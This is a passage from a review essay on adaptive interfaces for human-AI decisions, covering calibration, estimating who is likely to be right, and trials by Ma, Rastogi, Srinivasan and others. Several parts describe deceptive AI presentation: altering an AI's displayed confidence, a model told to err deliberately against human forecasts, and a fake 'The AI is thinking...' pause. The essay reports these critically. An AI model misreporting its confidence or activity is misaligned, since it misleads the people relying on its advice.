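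However, they measured how far people moved immediately after each source. Steering requires a difference that remains after people have seen both sources, and the published averages suggest that there was little or none. Reviews that contradicted the AI summary moved attitudes about 0.7 points further than reviews that agreed with it, averaged over both orders. Reviews that came first had nothing to contradict yet, so this gap must come from the roughly half of participants who read them second, and among them it would be about 1.3 points. That is enough to cancel the summary's advantage from coming first, so on this rough calculation, people's final ratings were no closer to the AI summary when they saw it first than when they saw it last.

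An early influence could still matter outside the laboratory, where people are free to stop reading. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it. They also found that people often didn't notice the summary's influence. The summary influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16%.

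Agarwal and colleagues also looked for order effects and found none on the quality of diagnoses. Radiologists who had seen the AI's prediction for a patient in one session did not lean towards it when they read the same case without AI at least two weeks later. This rules out a long-lasting anchoring effect, but not one that lasts for the half-minute in which someone makes a decision.

Wang and colleagues' results partly answer the two questions that Ganapini and colleagues left open. They suggest that the AI has a real but short-lived influence. This influence was similar to that of other people when the AI summary and the human reviews agreed, but weaker when they conflicted. Neither finding applies easily to a decision aid, because a product summary doesn't recommend a decision and no rating was right or wrong.

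The best evidence that timing changes final decisions comes from Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, where people followed wrong advice less often under the forcing designs. But those designs also made people wait, click or commit to an answer. They may have worked by making people look at the meal longer, in which case a designer could get the same result without relying on anchoring.

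## Whether a system can tell who is more likely to be right

Changing the order of work from case to case can help only if the system can usually identify who is more likely to be right. For each case, it needs estimates of how likely the AI and the person each are to be right, and it needs them before the correct answer is known. The scheme in *When not to help* (2025) needs only the person's chance of being right unaided, but it assumes that the AI's advice is never wrong.

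The AI's likelihood of being right is easier to estimate than the person's. A developer can run a model on thousands of cases with known answers, while a busy dermatologist might agree to label 20.

### The AI's confidence

Most adaptive schemes treat the AI's confidence as the likelihood that it is correct. This works if the confidence is calibrated, so that the AI is right about 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence. Logistic regression, the simple model that Ma and colleagues used, tends to be well calibrated without adjustment. Neural networks often aren't, so developers compare their confidence with their accuracy on test cases and rescale it.

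Calibration is not enough, because an AI that reported its average accuracy as its confidence in every case would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) therefore studies an AI's "metacognitive sensitivity", roughly how well its confidence separates the two.

Rescaling also assumes that new cases resemble the test cases. A skin model calibrated on one clinic's photographs might keep reporting 80% confidence at another clinic where it is right only 60% of the time. A dermatologist who is right 70% of the time there should overrule it, but the system would show her its answer first. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that its method's statistical guarantee fails when the data change in this way, though the method still cut calibration error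 from 0.14 to 0.08 when the questions switched to other languages. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models to report better confidence on mathematics problems, and the improvement mostly carried over to other subjects, but calibration there remained imperfect.

Language models also misjudge their own accuracy in a systematic way. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, which reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. One task was to predict how long someone of a given age and sex would live. When the prediction had to be within a year of the truth, the models reported 34% confidence on average, but their real chance of being right was under 10%. If an interface steered people by comparing their confidence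 with the AI's, it would often favor an AI like this on hard cases that the person should decide.

Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105). Five did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a developer can't infer good calibration from accuracy.

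Ma and colleagues avoided these problems in their experiments by picking cases on which the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. Their results therefore show how well the method works when the system's estimate of the AI's chance of being right is accurate.

### Why people's own confidence is a poor substitute

In Ma and colleagues' small study, people's ratings of their own confidence did not indicate how likely they were to be right. Other experiments also found a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more confident when they saw the AI's explanations, but their accuracy stayed at about 49%.

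People act on this confidence anyway. In the same study, each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds that someone would adopt conflicting advice by about 42%. A system that relied on self-reported confidence would let the most confident people decide, whether or not they were right.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the AI's confidence. This can help people who started out overconfident, but it also means that a self-confidence rating collected after someone has worked with the AI partly reflects the AI's confidence. Participants whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly tended to make less accurate final decisions with the AI (a correlation of −0.43).

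### Estimating a person's likelihood from similar cases

Ma and colleagues' alternative is based on the idea that people solve similar problems in similar ways. Someone who does well on cases like this one will probably do well on this one too. The difficulty is that nobody has answered enough similar cases, so the system builds a model of how the person decides and lets the model answer them instead. This takes four steps:

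1. **Collect answers.** The person decides 20 cases without any help.
2. **Fit a model.** The system fits a decision tree to those answers and turns it into if-then rules, such as "if the person is over 40 and has a degree, predict a high income".
3. **Let the person edit it.** They can add, delete or change rules, and check how many of their past answers conflict with each one.
4. **Apply it.** For a new case, the system finds the ten most similar cases with known answers, predicts how the person would have answered each, and counts how many of those predictions are right.

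Ma and colleagues chose rules after testing two editing interfaces with 20 people. Seven of the ten who saw their decisions drawn as a tree said the tree didn't represent how they thought. One explained that he sometimes started with age and sometimes with education, which a single tree can't show.

The system gives closer cases more weight:

correctness likelihood = average over the ten cases of [*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × 0.5], where *w* = 2 / (2 + distance)

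Here *c* is 1 if the person's predicted answer to that case is right and 0 if it is wrong. An identical case has distance zero and weight one, so it counts fully. A very distant case has weight near zero and contributes about 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

Suppose all ten cases are at distance 2, so each has a weight of 0.5. A case the person would get right contributes 0.75, and one they would get wrong contributes 0.25. If they would get eight right, the estimate is (8 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.65, so the system favors the person over an AI with 60% confidence. If they would get only five right, the estimate is 0.50 and the system favors the same AI. Under a simpler rule that trusts the AI only above 70% confidence, the interface would prompt this person to doubt the AI, even though they would do no better than chance on their own.

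The formula has a consequence that matters for unusual cases. The table shows the estimate when all ten cases are equally far away.

| Predicted right, out of ten | Distance 0.5 | Distance 2 | Distance 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As cases become less like those on file, a capable person's estimated likelihood of being right falls towards 0.50. With two options, an AI's confidence in its chosen answer is never below 0.50, so the method tends to favour the AI on such cases, where the AI's confidence is also least reliable. A designer could fix this by also lowering the AI's estimated likelihood of being right as cases become less like those on file.

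### How well the estimator worked

Ma and colleagues tested the estimator on 30 people recruited online, who made 20 further decisions without AI. The fitted rules predicted 77.5% of these decisions, and the edited rules 80.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the editing may not be worth people's time.

People's average estimated likelihood of being right had a correlation of 0.482 with their actual accuracy, so the estimates explained about 23% of the variation in accuracy between people. The system can roughly tell who is good at the task, but steering people's trust also requires knowing which cases each person is good at.

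The more relevant test used complementary cases, in which only the person or only the AI was right. The estimator favoured the right party in 76.4% of them, compared with 66.7% for the rule that trusts the AI above 70% confidence. People working alone were right about 70% of the time, so that rule in effect compares the AI with an average person. Using a personal estimate instead added about ten percentage points.

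That gain applies to few cases. I estimate that about six of the 20 cases were complementary for a typical participant, based on the accuracy of people who worked without AI in the main experiment. Ten percent of six cases is about three in every hundred decisions. Ma and colleagues also say the improvement was not very large, and suggest that people and the AI were too alike for the estimator's value to be apparent.

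The task also suited the method, because each case had five facts and two possible answers, and thousands of similar cases were on file. Ma and colleagues don't know whether the method would work for experts, and say that rules may not suit text or images. Rules may also fail to capture the decisions of people who rely on intuition.

### What a wrong estimate does to the person

Even a system that correctly estimates how likely the AI and the person are to be right will often favour the wrong one. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being right, the person has a 65% chance, and their errors are independent. Only the person is right in 26% of such cases, and only the AI is right in 21%. The system correctly favours the person, but the AI is right in 45% of the cases where exactly one of them is.

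When the two likelihoods are this close, a mistaken estimate does little harm, but large errors are more serious. Suppose a dermatologist is right about a type of lesion 85% of the time, the system estimates 60%, and the AI is right 70% of the time. The system shows her the AI's label first, and if she accepts it, her chance of being right drops from 85% to 70%. If the system overrates her instead, it may hide advice she needs.

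Such errors could persist. Ma and colleagues did not update their model of each person during the 20 cases with AI help, so anyone who improved would have stayed underrated. Updating it would be difficult because Adaptive Workflow asks for an unaided answer only when it rates the person above the AI. If it wrongly rated the dermatologist below the AI, it would never collect the answers that could reveal the mistake. A designer could solve this by asking for her answer first in some randomly chosen cases, but the system would then steer her less often.

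Wrong estimates can also affect how people see themselves. Among the 59 participants who saw the two likelihoods, 14 doubted that the system could estimate their ability, and five said that low figures made them less confident. One "began to question my capability somewhat", a loss of confidence that was unwarranted if the figure was wrong.

### Learning whom to rely on from results

Another approach learns from outcomes instead of modeling how the person thinks. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses *contextual bandits*, algorithms that learn by trial and error which choice is best in each situation and update their strategy after every reward. They are named after slot machines, because a gambler facing several machines also has to play them to find out which pays best.

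Their algorithm receives the facts of the case, the AI's answer, the human-AI team's decision and, if there is one, the person's own first answer. It predicts the best answer, then marks each opinion that matches as trustworthy. If none matches, it can offer its own answer.

Henrique and Santos ran three versions of the algorithm on recorded decisions from earlier experiments. In one experiment, people predicted whether someone would want to see their speed date again. In another, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel from videos. In the third, people estimated the risk that a defendant would break the terms of their release. The table shows some of their totals converted to accuracy, or to points out of 100 for the risk estimates.

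| | AI alone | Person with AI | Best algorithm | Worst algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating (one of three groups) | 70% | 64% | 94% | 40% |
| Bowel growths | 87% | 85% | 96% | 75% |
| Defendants (usual order, answer first) | 60 | 58 | 68 | 50 |

The best results are impressive, but a different version performed best on each dataset, and the worst version did worse than the team it was meant to improve. A hospital would have to know in advance which version to use.

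The same cases also came up repeatedly. The endoscopists made 8,619 diagnoses of 504 growths, or about 17 per growth. In the dating data, the AI was right in exactly 70% of trials in all three groups, which suggests that participants saw the same few profiles. The algorithms may have partly learned the answers to recurring cases, which wouldn't help with a new patient.

The method also needs immediate, accurate feedback, which Henrique and Santos acknowledge arrives late or never in many jobs. And because the algorithm uses the team's decision as an input, it can't be used to decide whether to show the AI's advice before the person has thought about the case. Instead, it gives its own advice after the team has decided. No one has yet seen that advice while making a decision, so we don't know whether people would follow it.

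### Predicting how people respond to each design

A designer may know whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right and still not know what the person will do with the AI's advice. A stubborn expert may ignore the AI's answer when it is shown first, and a nervous novice may abandon a good answer as soon as the AI disagrees. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) built a model that predicts these responses.

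It starts with how people decide alone, giving each fact about a case a weight. Each form of assistance then changes the weights. When the AI's answer comes first, the weights shift towards or away from that answer, and they shift further if the AI is more confident. When the person answers first, the shift depends on whether the AI agrees. If people see only an explanation, they give more weight to the facts it highlights.

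Li and colleagues tested the model on 202 people who judged whether patients had diabetes from six facts, such as age and blood glucose. The AI was right 87% of the time. The model predicted 80% of final decisions when people saw the AI's advice first, 82.5% when they answered first, and 71.5% when they saw only an explanation. It predicted 67.3% of decisions made without AI, perhaps because it treated everyone as an average person there. Ma and colleagues' individual rules did better on the task in their own study, which suggests that the 20 unaided answers are worth collecting.

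In the model, seeing the advice first also influenced people who scored high on a short test of reflective thinking more than it influenced intuitive people. Li and colleagues suggest that the reflective people had noticed how good the AI was. If so, the same display may influence some people through careful judgement and others through anchoring.

In principle, a system could simulate how a person would respond to each design and pick the design most likely to lead to a right answer, though Li and colleagues did not try this. The system would still need a calibrated AI, because predicting that someone will follow advice is useful only with a reliable estimate of how likely the advice is to be right.

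### Tasks without answers on file

Ma and colleagues' method requires a set of similar cases with known answers. A person who asks a chatbot to review a contract has no such set. A language model might instead estimate how hard the task is for people, or how much this person knows.

Language models are poor at judging how difficult questions are for students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of exam questions that students had answered. The average correlation with the questions' actual difficulty was 0.28, and only 0.13 for medical questions. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The more advanced models tended to overestimate students, apparently because questions that are hard for people are often trivial for a model. Asking the models to imagine being a weak student gave inconsistent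 results.

Training on real results helps somewhat. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model trained on about 1,000 labelled questions predicted difficulty better than any of the large models, while GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. But open-ended tasks lack this kind of training data.

Predicting how a particular person will do is also difficult. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four openly available models could use students' mathematics practice records to predict if each student would get the next question right. Always predicting "right" would have scored 51.3%, and the best model beat that by only five points. Llama-3.3-70B predicted just 12.6% of the wrong answers. A system that used such a model to decide when to steer people towards advice would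 leave them to think for themselves when they most needed it.

Other researchers have tried to infer expertise from what people write. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, had seven models read a company's Slack messages and rate 27 employees' knowledge of various topics. The best model's ratings differed from the employees' own by 21 points out of 100 on average, and having more messages from someone helped little. The employees may also have misjudged their own knowledge.

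A single question reveals even less, since anyone can paste in jargon they don't understand. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, found that a model's guesses about the same user's expertise often changed from one run to the next. When the chatbot first asked the user about the topic, its estimates became nearly three times as accurate after an average of 1.2 exchanges. This seems the most promising of these methods, although identifying someone as a novice is far from enough to estimate their chance of being right.

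Expertise also shifts as people work. In *ExPerT* (2026), participants rated themselves differently from one subtopic to the next, and lowered their ratings when they met unfamiliar concepts. In one *RecQuest* (2025) design, the estimate of a user's knowledge can rise during a conversation but never fall, so it couldn't reflect such a drop.

The direction of people's errors may be easier to estimate than their chance of being right. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) includes instructions for a model to judge whether human forecasts are too high or too low, and then to err deliberately in the opposite direction. If people say 40% and the model estimates 50%, it could answer 60% so that the average is 50%. However, anyone who took that answer as the model's actual estimate would be misled.

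### When the AI is better at almost everything

All these methods are most useful when the person and the AI are about equally good. As the AI improves, the person is the better judge in fewer cases, and those cases become harder to find.

The table compares Ma and colleagues' task with a hypothetical one where the AI is right 95% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the person's. For both tasks, I assume that an estimator picks the right party in 76.4% of complementary cases of either kind and that the person always follows it.

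| | AI 70% accurate, person 72% | AI 95% accurate, person 72% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 68.4% |
| Only the AI right | 14% | 26.6% |
| Only the person right | 16% | 3.6% |
| Accuracy when following the estimator | 78.9% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy when always following the AI | 70% | 95% |

The same estimator adds almost nine points in the first task but loses more than three in the second, where it overrules more correct AI answers than incorrect ones. A better-calibrated estimator would avoid this loss by almost always favouring the AI. The scheme would then show advice first nearly every time, and its estimate of the person would hardly matter. AI has already shown a similar advantage on simple tasks. It was more accurate than people at every confidence level in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, and it beat the human-AI team in all three of Henrique and Santos's datasets.

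People may still have something to contribute. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a physician who combines an AI's prediction with her own training, experience and observations of the patient. Her observations can improve the decision even if, working alone, she would do much worse than the AI. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives thresholds for when an organisation should assist its workers and when it should automate their task. The thresholds depend on how much the worker's information overlaps with the AI's.

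The more accurate the AI is, the stronger a physician's evidence must be to overrule it. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the AI was right 70% of the time, so evidence favoring a different answer by more than about 2.3 to 1 was enough. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she needs evidence stronger than 19 to 1. A test result that the AI never saw could be that strong, but Ma and colleagues' estimator would not account for it because it predicts her answer only from the facts on file.

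## Whether adaptive schemes make joint decisions more accurate

Researchers have tested three kinds of adaptive scheme on people. Changing the order of work according to whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right raised accuracy by a few percentage points. Giving people more time when the AI was unsure prevented some errors but left overall accuracy about the same. Adding explanations or pauses according to how much people trusted the AI produced larger gains, but the researchers measured them only on decisions where the person and the AI disagreed. None of these experiments shows that steering people through their biases works better than informing them openly.

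### Ma and colleagues' main trial

Ma and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed 289 valid responses. All the participants lived in the United States and had at least a bachelor's degree. They first made the 20 unaided predictions that the system used to model them, then predicted 20 more people's incomes using one of five designs. The AI was right in 14 of these last 20 cases. Participants didn't find out whether their answers were right. Those who scored above 80% earned a 50-cent bonus.

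| Design | What people saw | Correct decisions | p-value against AI confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | No AI | 72.1% | |
| AI confidence | The recommendation and the AI's confidence | 72.0% | |
| Direct Display | The recommendation and both parties' likelihood of being right | 75.8% | .078 |
| Adaptive Workflow | The recommendation, after a first answer if the person was rated higher | 76.7% | .027 |
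| Adaptive Recommendation | An explanation, and the recommendation only if the AI was rated higher | 75.4% | .078 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if two designs were equally good. By convention, researchers look for a value below .05, and only Adaptive Workflow met that standard. It outperformed the AI confidence display by 4.7 percentage points, or about one more correct answer in 20.

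Ma and colleagues say that all three of their designs achieved complementary performance, because each was more accurate than the AI alone (70%) or people alone (72.1%). They don't report a significance test against people alone. Based on their published averages and standard deviations, Adaptive Workflow's lead of 4.6 points over people alone has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The gain is probably real, but it could be as small as one point.

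The gain came from people agreeing less with wrong advice. They agreed with it significantly less often under Adaptive Workflow and Adaptive Recommendation than with the AI confidence display, and perhaps less often under Direct Display (p = .07). Agreement with right advice did not differ significantly. When the AI was right, people working alone were also right 80% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

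All participants saw the same 20 cases, so the AI made only six different mistakes. It was highly confident in just two of them. Ma and colleagues found that Direct Display and Adaptive Workflow helped people reject these confident mistakes, which people can't spot from the AI's displayed confidence. The result is encouraging, but it depends on two cases, and two other cases might have produced a different result.

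### Whether steering beat open information

Direct Display did about as well as the two designs that steered people without telling them, scoring 0.9 points below Adaptive Workflow and 0.4 points above Adaptive Recommendation. Ma and colleagues don't report a test of these overall differences. By the same rough calculation as before, the true effect of Adaptive Workflow could be anywhere from two points worse than that of Direct Display to four points better. A trial would need about 1,300 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 0.9 points, and this one had fewer than 60 per group.

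The three designs performed differently when the system rated the person higher than the AI. If the AI was wrong, people using Direct Display did worse than those using Adaptive Recommendation, who never saw the wrong answer. If the AI was right, people using Adaptive Recommendation did worse than those using either of the other designs, because it had hidden good advice. These effects roughly cancelled out.

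The three designs did not differ significantly when the system rated the AI higher, which is when anchoring is supposed to help. In these cases, all four groups with AI assistance, including the one that saw only the AI's confidence, got the recommendation immediately, so the trial has no comparison that could show whether anchoring increased accuracy. The distinguishing feature of Adaptive Workflow was that it sometimes made people answer first, which is cognitive forcing.

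The trial also doesn't show whether adapting to each case mattered. No group answered first in all 20 cases, so the benefit might have come from answering first, regardless of which cases people did it in. The trial also had no group in which the AI's confidence alone determined the order, so it can't show how much the estimate of the person's ability contributed.

Participants' comments suggest that many of them didn't use the designs as intended. Only 32% of the Direct Display group said they followed whichever party had the higher figure, while 25% ignored the figures and 23% doubted them. Others consulted the figures only when they disagreed with the AI or felt unsure. In the group using Adaptive Workflow, an implicit design, 46% said the changing order had little influence on them because they always treated the AI as a second opinion.

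People found Direct Display and Adaptive Workflow significantly more complex than the AI confidence display. Adaptive Recommendation avoided this, but its users learned to be sceptical of the AI. They agreed with it least of any group, even when the system rated the AI higher. When the AI was unsure but right, they did significantly worse than people who saw its confidence. Reported trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the designs, so the schemes seem to have changed how much people relied on the AI without changing how much they trusted it.

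### More time when the AI is unsure

Rastogi and colleagues built their scheme on their earlier finding that people disagree with wrong advice more often when they have more time. Time is limited in many jobs. A company that screens thousands of invoices for fraud, for example, can't examine each one at length. They therefore proposed giving people as much time as possible when the AI is unsure and as little as possible when it is confident, while keeping the average time fixed:

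average time = (share of unsure cases × long time) + (share of confident cases × short time)

If half the cases are of each kind, the average time is 17.5 seconds and the short time is 10 seconds, then the long time is 25 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal if extra time never lowers accuracy when the AI is unsure and never raises it when the AI is confident. The proof rests mainly on those assumptions, so the important question is whether real people behave that way.

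Their second experiment tested the rule on 479 people, who predicted whether each of 40 students would pass a class. The researchers trained the AI on seven facts about each student but showed participants ten, so that people would have information the AI lacked. As in the first experiment, participants heard that the AI was 85% accurate, but its real accuracy on these students was 60%.

| Group | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
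|---|---|---|
| People alone, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| With AI, same time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| With AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| With AI, more time when it was unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Changing the time had almost no effect by itself. When the interface also showed the AI's confidence, people caught significantly more of its low-confidence mistakes, though still far fewer than people who never saw its advice. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with AI, and none of them was more accurate than people working alone.

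The AI was unsure and wrong in about ten of the 40 cases, so an improvement of 7.4 points on those cases should have raised overall accuracy by almost two points compared with giving everyone the same time. The actual difference was 0.4 points, so people must have done slightly worse on the other cases. Collins noticed the same trade-off across the whole experiment. Whenever a group followed wrong advice less often, it also followed right advice less often.

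People who got more time under the timing rule without being told why also agreed less often with the AI's confident predictions (84% of the time, compared with 88% in the groups with constant or random time). Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the long waits, which came only when the AI was unsure, made the AI seem worse than it was. Showing people the AI's confidence reduced this distrust.

No group saw the AI's confidence while getting the same time for every case, so the confidence label alone, rather than the varied time, might have produced the improvement. Neither this experiment nor Ma and colleagues' trial gives designers a good reason to hide such information from users.

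### Adapting to how much people trust the AI

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adapted the interface to the user's current trust in the AI, without estimating whether the user or the AI was more likely to be right. Participants in their experiments each worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

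Lay people chose between two answers to school science questions, and doctors chose among four possible diagnoses. Either 30 lay people or 20 doctors used each version of the interface. Doctors with high trust in the AI accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower trust. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at higher trust.

The researchers tried to correct both tendencies. When trust fell below 5, the interface added an explanation supporting the AI's answer. When trust rose above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. They measured the effects on decisions where the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

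| | Low trust, supporting explanation | High trust, reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted error | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% |
| Both kinds of error together | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Accuracy | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

The ranges cover the doctors and two versions of the science task, one with a calibrated AI and one with an overconfident AI. Most of the low-trust improvements and all of the high-trust ones were statistically significant. Using both kinds of explanation in the same session worked better than using either alone.

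Unlike Ma and colleagues, Srinivasan and Thomason also tested using their interventions on every case. Always showing a supporting explanation helped less than showing it only when trust was low, and it made the doctors less accurate. Always giving reasons for doubt also helped less. This is the best evidence so far that adapting an interface can be better than using the same design throughout.

The researchers also tested pauses on the science questions. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds before a final decision reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, the interface instead displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, although the AI was doing no extra processing. This did not reduce under-reliance. The explanations that worked gave people something to evaluate, so the results don't show that designers need to exploit a bias to raise reliance.

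The gains over all decisions would be smaller than the table suggests. Given their accuracy, the lay people and the calibrated AI would disagree on about 43% of the science questions if their errors were independent. A ten-point gain on those questions would add about four points overall, and less if the interface intervened only when trust was very high or low. The comparisons at a given level of trust are also imperfect, because an intervention can change people's later trust. The people with low trust in one group may therefore differ from those with low trust in another.

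A real system would also have to measure how much its user trusts it. Asking after every decision would be tiresome, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer trust well from people's behaviour. The best of the five methods they tried had a correlation of 0.51 with reported trust, and none reliably identified moments of high or low trust. The thresholds also don't account for whether trust is justified. A person who rates their trust in an excellent AI at 9 may trust it the right amount, and giving them reasons for doubt could make their decisions worse.

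### Why the gains are small

When the person and the AI are both wrong, choosing between their answers can't produce a correct one. That would happen in about 14% of Ma and colleagues' cases, so even perfect choices would give only about 86% accuracy.

Always following the system's estimator would have given about 79% accuracy. People using Adaptive Workflow scored 76.7%, so a more persuasive interface could have added only about two points. A perfect estimator could have added another seven. Getting the remaining 14% of cases right would have required new information or better judgement from the person or the AI.

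Ma and colleagues suggest training AI systems to be good at the cases people find hard. This could help more than redesigning the interface, because it would create more complementary cases. Rastogi and colleagues tried to create such cases by giving people three extra facts, but overall accuracy didn't improve. People evidently also need to recognise when their extra information should override the AI.

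Richer displays don't necessarily help people tell right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared ways of breaking down advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The displays changed how often people agreed with the AI, in almost exactly the pattern expected if people agreed more often with right and wrong advice alike. People became no better at telling the two apart. Agreeing more often still raised accuracy, because people who overrode the AI were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

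In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a more elaborate system, which chooses both how to present the advice and whether to consult the person at all. Given the person's first answer and confidence in each case, it either uses the AI's answer directly or shows the person the advice, possibly with the AI's stated confidence altered, and combines the two answers. They tested it on simulated people, using a model fitted to Vodrahalli and colleagues' data on how people respond to advice.

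| | Paintings | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Person sees unaltered advice | 76.8% | 72.2% |
| Person sees advice with altered confidence | 77.6% | 73.3% |
| AI's answer used every time | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| Best version of the learned scheme | 77.8% | 80.6% |

Altering the displayed confidence raised accuracy by about one point in each task. For sarcasm, using the AI's answer directly added over five points, and the learned scheme added three more by consulting the person in about 10% of cases. For paintings, the scheme was hardly better than the AI alone. These figures assume no penalty for consulting people. With a modest penalty, the scheme stopped consulting them about paintings altogether. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that when to involve a person can matter more than how to present the advice, but the results still need testing on real people.

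### When to withhold advice, assist or automate

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* models mathematically when AI assistance helps. It treats the evidence about a case as a set of cues, such as facts or lines of reasoning. The person and the AI each have some of these cues, and their *overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

*Correlation neglect* means treating overlapping evidence as independent, as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did. In the model, a person who neglects overlap completely adds up the evidence like this:

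combined evidence = own evidence + *w* × AI's evidence

Both kinds of evidence are log-odds, and *w* is the weight the person puts on the AI's evidence. The paper calls *w* trust, although *w* describes reliance. When *w* = 1, the person gives the AI's evidence the full weight it would deserve if it were independent of their own. If much of it repeats cues the person has already used, they count those cues twice and become too sure of what the cues suggest.

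Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse on average than the person or the AI alone. Correlation neglect and poor weighting can reduce accuracy in two ways. A weak AI whose evidence largely overlaps with people's own can make them less accurate than they would be alone, because it adds little beyond repeating what they already know. A strong AI can be so accurate that the person's input mainly adds mistakes.

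The model gives exact boundaries between these situations. Let *q* be the AI's capability divided by the person's, and let *v* be the overlap. Capability measures how informative a party's evidence is, and determines its accuracy:

accuracy = Φ(√(capability / 2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Assistance makes the person more accurate than they would be alone if *q* is above the first boundary, and makes the team more accurate than the AI alone if *q* is below the second:

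first boundary = (*w* + 2*v* − 2) / *w*

second boundary = (2*w* − 1 + √((2*w* − 1)² + 8*wv*)) / (4*wv*)

The resulting rule is to withhold the AI's advice below the first boundary, show it between the two, and let the AI decide alone above the second. If the first boundary is zero or negative, there is never a reason to withhold advice. The table applies the rule to a person who is right 70% of the time. The right-hand column uses 0.285, the average weight that the paper estimated from real behaviour.

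| Overlap | Full weight on the AI | Weight of 0.285 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Assist if the AI is up to 90% accurate; automate above that | Assist up to 76%; automate above that |
| 50% | Assist up to 75%; automate above that | Assist up to 72%; automate above that |
| 90% | Withhold below 68%; assist from 68% to 71%; automate above that | Withhold below 61%; assist from 61% to 70%; automate above that |

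When a person's evidence overlaps heavily with the AI's, the team does better than either alone only within a narrow range of AI accuracy. Giving the AI less weight protects people from double-counting a weak AI's evidence, but it wastes a strong AI's evidence, so automation becomes the better choice at a lower level of AI accuracy. Raising everyone's reliance to the "correct" level can therefore reduce accuracy if people still ignore the overlap.

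The estimate of 0.285 comes from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They first answered alone, then consulted one of two language models, after which they could change their answer. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 people. Assistance raised their accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. People working with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, significantly below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. People working with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b scored 79.5% and the model alone scored 78.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

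The paper then simulated something close to an adaptive scheme, with a user who always followed it. Whenever the person and the AI disagreed, the computer chose the answer more likely to be right, based on the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. This raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o, which still left the team slightly below the model alone. With Llama-3.1-8b it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Real users could read and judge the model's reasoning, which apparently helped more than comparing probabilities.

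This result supports leaving some decisions to people when the AI is fallible and its reasoning can be checked. It also shows that steering could add little with a strong AI, even if everyone complied. Both models date from 2024, and the framework implies that as AI systems improve, they will do better alone on more tasks, unless people get better at combining the AI's evidence with their own.

### How these results compare with other human-AI teams

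Ma and colleagues' gains look better when compared with the average result in the field. The 2024 meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes that Collins cites found that, on average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, although 0.64 better than people alone. People using Adaptive Workflow outperformed the better of the two, in this case people alone, by roughly 0.46 standard deviations.

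The choice of task probably explains part of this. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the meta-analysis found that teams typically did better than either the people or the AI alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Teams also tended to lose accuracy in decision tasks but gain in creating content. Ma and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, though people turned out to be slightly more accurate. The same design might help much less when the AI is more accurate than the people.

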